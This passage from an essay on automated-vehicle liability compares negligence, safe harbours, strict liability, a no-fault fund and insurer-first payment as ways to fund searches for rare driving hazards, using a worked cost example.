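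Aviation rules protect some safety information. US courts cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in claims for damages, but they can admit the facts that investigators collected. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. Britain's air accident investigators avoid assigning blame, but in *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014) the Court of Appeal allowed a claimant to use their report as evidence.

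None of these rules would keep a manufacturer's safety case out of court. A US law on dangerous roads is a closer model. Congress worried that states would avoid listing their most dangerous locations if injured people could use the lists against them in court, so it barred courts from admitting as evidence the information that states collect for certain federal safety programmes. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the law but held that it does not protect records an agency made for other purposes.

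The same approach could work for rare driving hazards. Companies could report them to a shared database, and claimants could not use those reports to prove fault. The car's logs, the test results and the safety case would remain available to claimants, so that a company could not hide an embarrassing document just by submitting it to the database.

### Who would pay to look for an unknown hazard?

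Reformers have proposed several ways to change who pays for a crash. Suppose a hazard that nobody has described will cause $10 million of injuries over a fleet's lifetime. The manufacturer could spend $1 million on a search with a 50% chance of finding the hazard, and if the search succeeded, a fix would cost another $2 million.

With the search, the expected total is $7 million: $1 million for the search, half of the $2 million for the fix, and half of the $10 million for the injuries if the search fails. The search therefore saves $3 million on average. The table shows whether it would also save the manufacturer money.

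| Rule | Who bears a risk nobody could discover | Manufacturer's cost without the search | With the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if courts excuse the lack of a search | The injured person | $0 | $2 million |
| Safe harbour for certified systems | The injured person | $0 | At least $1 million |
| Strict liability for the ADS maker | The ADS maker | $10 million | $7 million |
| Fund with a flat levy per mile, if the manufacturer's fleet drives 20% of the miles | All the companies that pay in | $2 million | $3 million |
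| Insurer pays first and cannot recover from a separate manufacturer | The insurer, and then operators through premiums | $0 | $2 million |

In this case, only strict liability makes the search worthwhile for the manufacturer. A negligence rule would too if courts could tell that a careful company would have searched, but it is hard to prove what a search would have found when the company never did one.

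### A safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all claims if it has met the official standard. American Trucking Associations' *ATA Backs Bill to Preserve Universal Vehicle Safety Regs* (2026) supports the Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act, which would create one. It argues that NHTSA weighs engineering evidence, costs and public comments, while a jury sees one terrible crash in hindsight. Carney's *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (2026) goes further and blames lawyers who profit from crashes for delaying safer cars.

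Protecting companies that meet the safety rules is a problem for rare events, because the protection would be broadest where testing provides the least evidence. The injured person would bear the losses from whatever the tests missed.

A safe harbour would be reasonable for a specific behaviour that NHTSA had tested thoroughly, but it shouldn't cover situations that nobody examined. Supporters can cite *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most claims about its design. But the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application for that approval, and NHTSA does not approve cars.

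### Strict liability for the ADS maker

In *Machines without Principals* (2014), the law professor David Vladeck proposed strict liability for crashes that nobody can explain or fairly blame on anyone. The manufacturer would pay even for a hazard it could not have discovered. It would then have a reason to search for hazards, and would gain nothing in these cases by keeping them out of its records.

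Critics object that this penalises a safer technology, because a human driver pays only when at fault. Judging by Waymo's crash figures, the penalty would probably be small. If the average injury crash costs $100,000, a company with Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would spend about 7 cents a mile to pay for all of them, including those that other drivers caused. Human drivers have 3.77 such crashes per million miles, so they would spend about 19 cents a mile even if they paid for only half. A company with a worse record than Waymo's would pay more.

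Small developers are more vulnerable because one serious crash could bankrupt them. Compulsory insurance would remove much of that risk, but the premiums might keep some developers out of the market.

### A no-fault fund

Carrie Schroll, in *Splitting the Bill* (2015), proposed replacing lawsuits over self-driving crashes with a national insurance fund. A levy on every mile driven could finance it. New Zealand has a broader scheme, which has compensated people for accidental injuries regardless of fault since 1974 and is partly funded by a charge on petrol.

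A fund works well for unforeseeable crashes. The injured person only has to show that a self-driving vehicle caused the injury, and a company can describe a hazard openly because nobody will use the description to prove fault.

The main weakness of a flat levy is that it charges careful and careless companies the same amount per mile. In the example above, the manufacturer would lose $1 million by searching, because most of the benefit goes to the other companies in the fund. The fund could charge companies with more crashes a higher rate, but very rare events appear too seldom in a company's record for this to work well. A discount for reporting new hazards would be a better incentive, as long as the fund checked that the reports were useful.

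### Insurer-first payment

Britain's 2018 law makes the insurer pay first. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, supported keeping that scheme. The scheme gets money to injured people quickly and gives insurers a reason to demand better data before they cover a fleet.

But a separate manufacturer may pay nothing for an undiscoverable hazard, because the insurer can recover from it only by proving carelessness or a defect. Insurers could charge more for cars with a poor record, which would make those cars harder to sell. That would give manufacturers a reason to prevent common crashes, but hardly any reason to address a hazard that has not yet appeared in any claim.

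Lawmakers could solve this by combining insurer-first payment with strict liability for the ADS manufacturer. The insurer would pay the injured person and then recover the money from the manufacturer without proving a defect. In the example, the manufacturer would again face $10 million without the search and $7 million with it.
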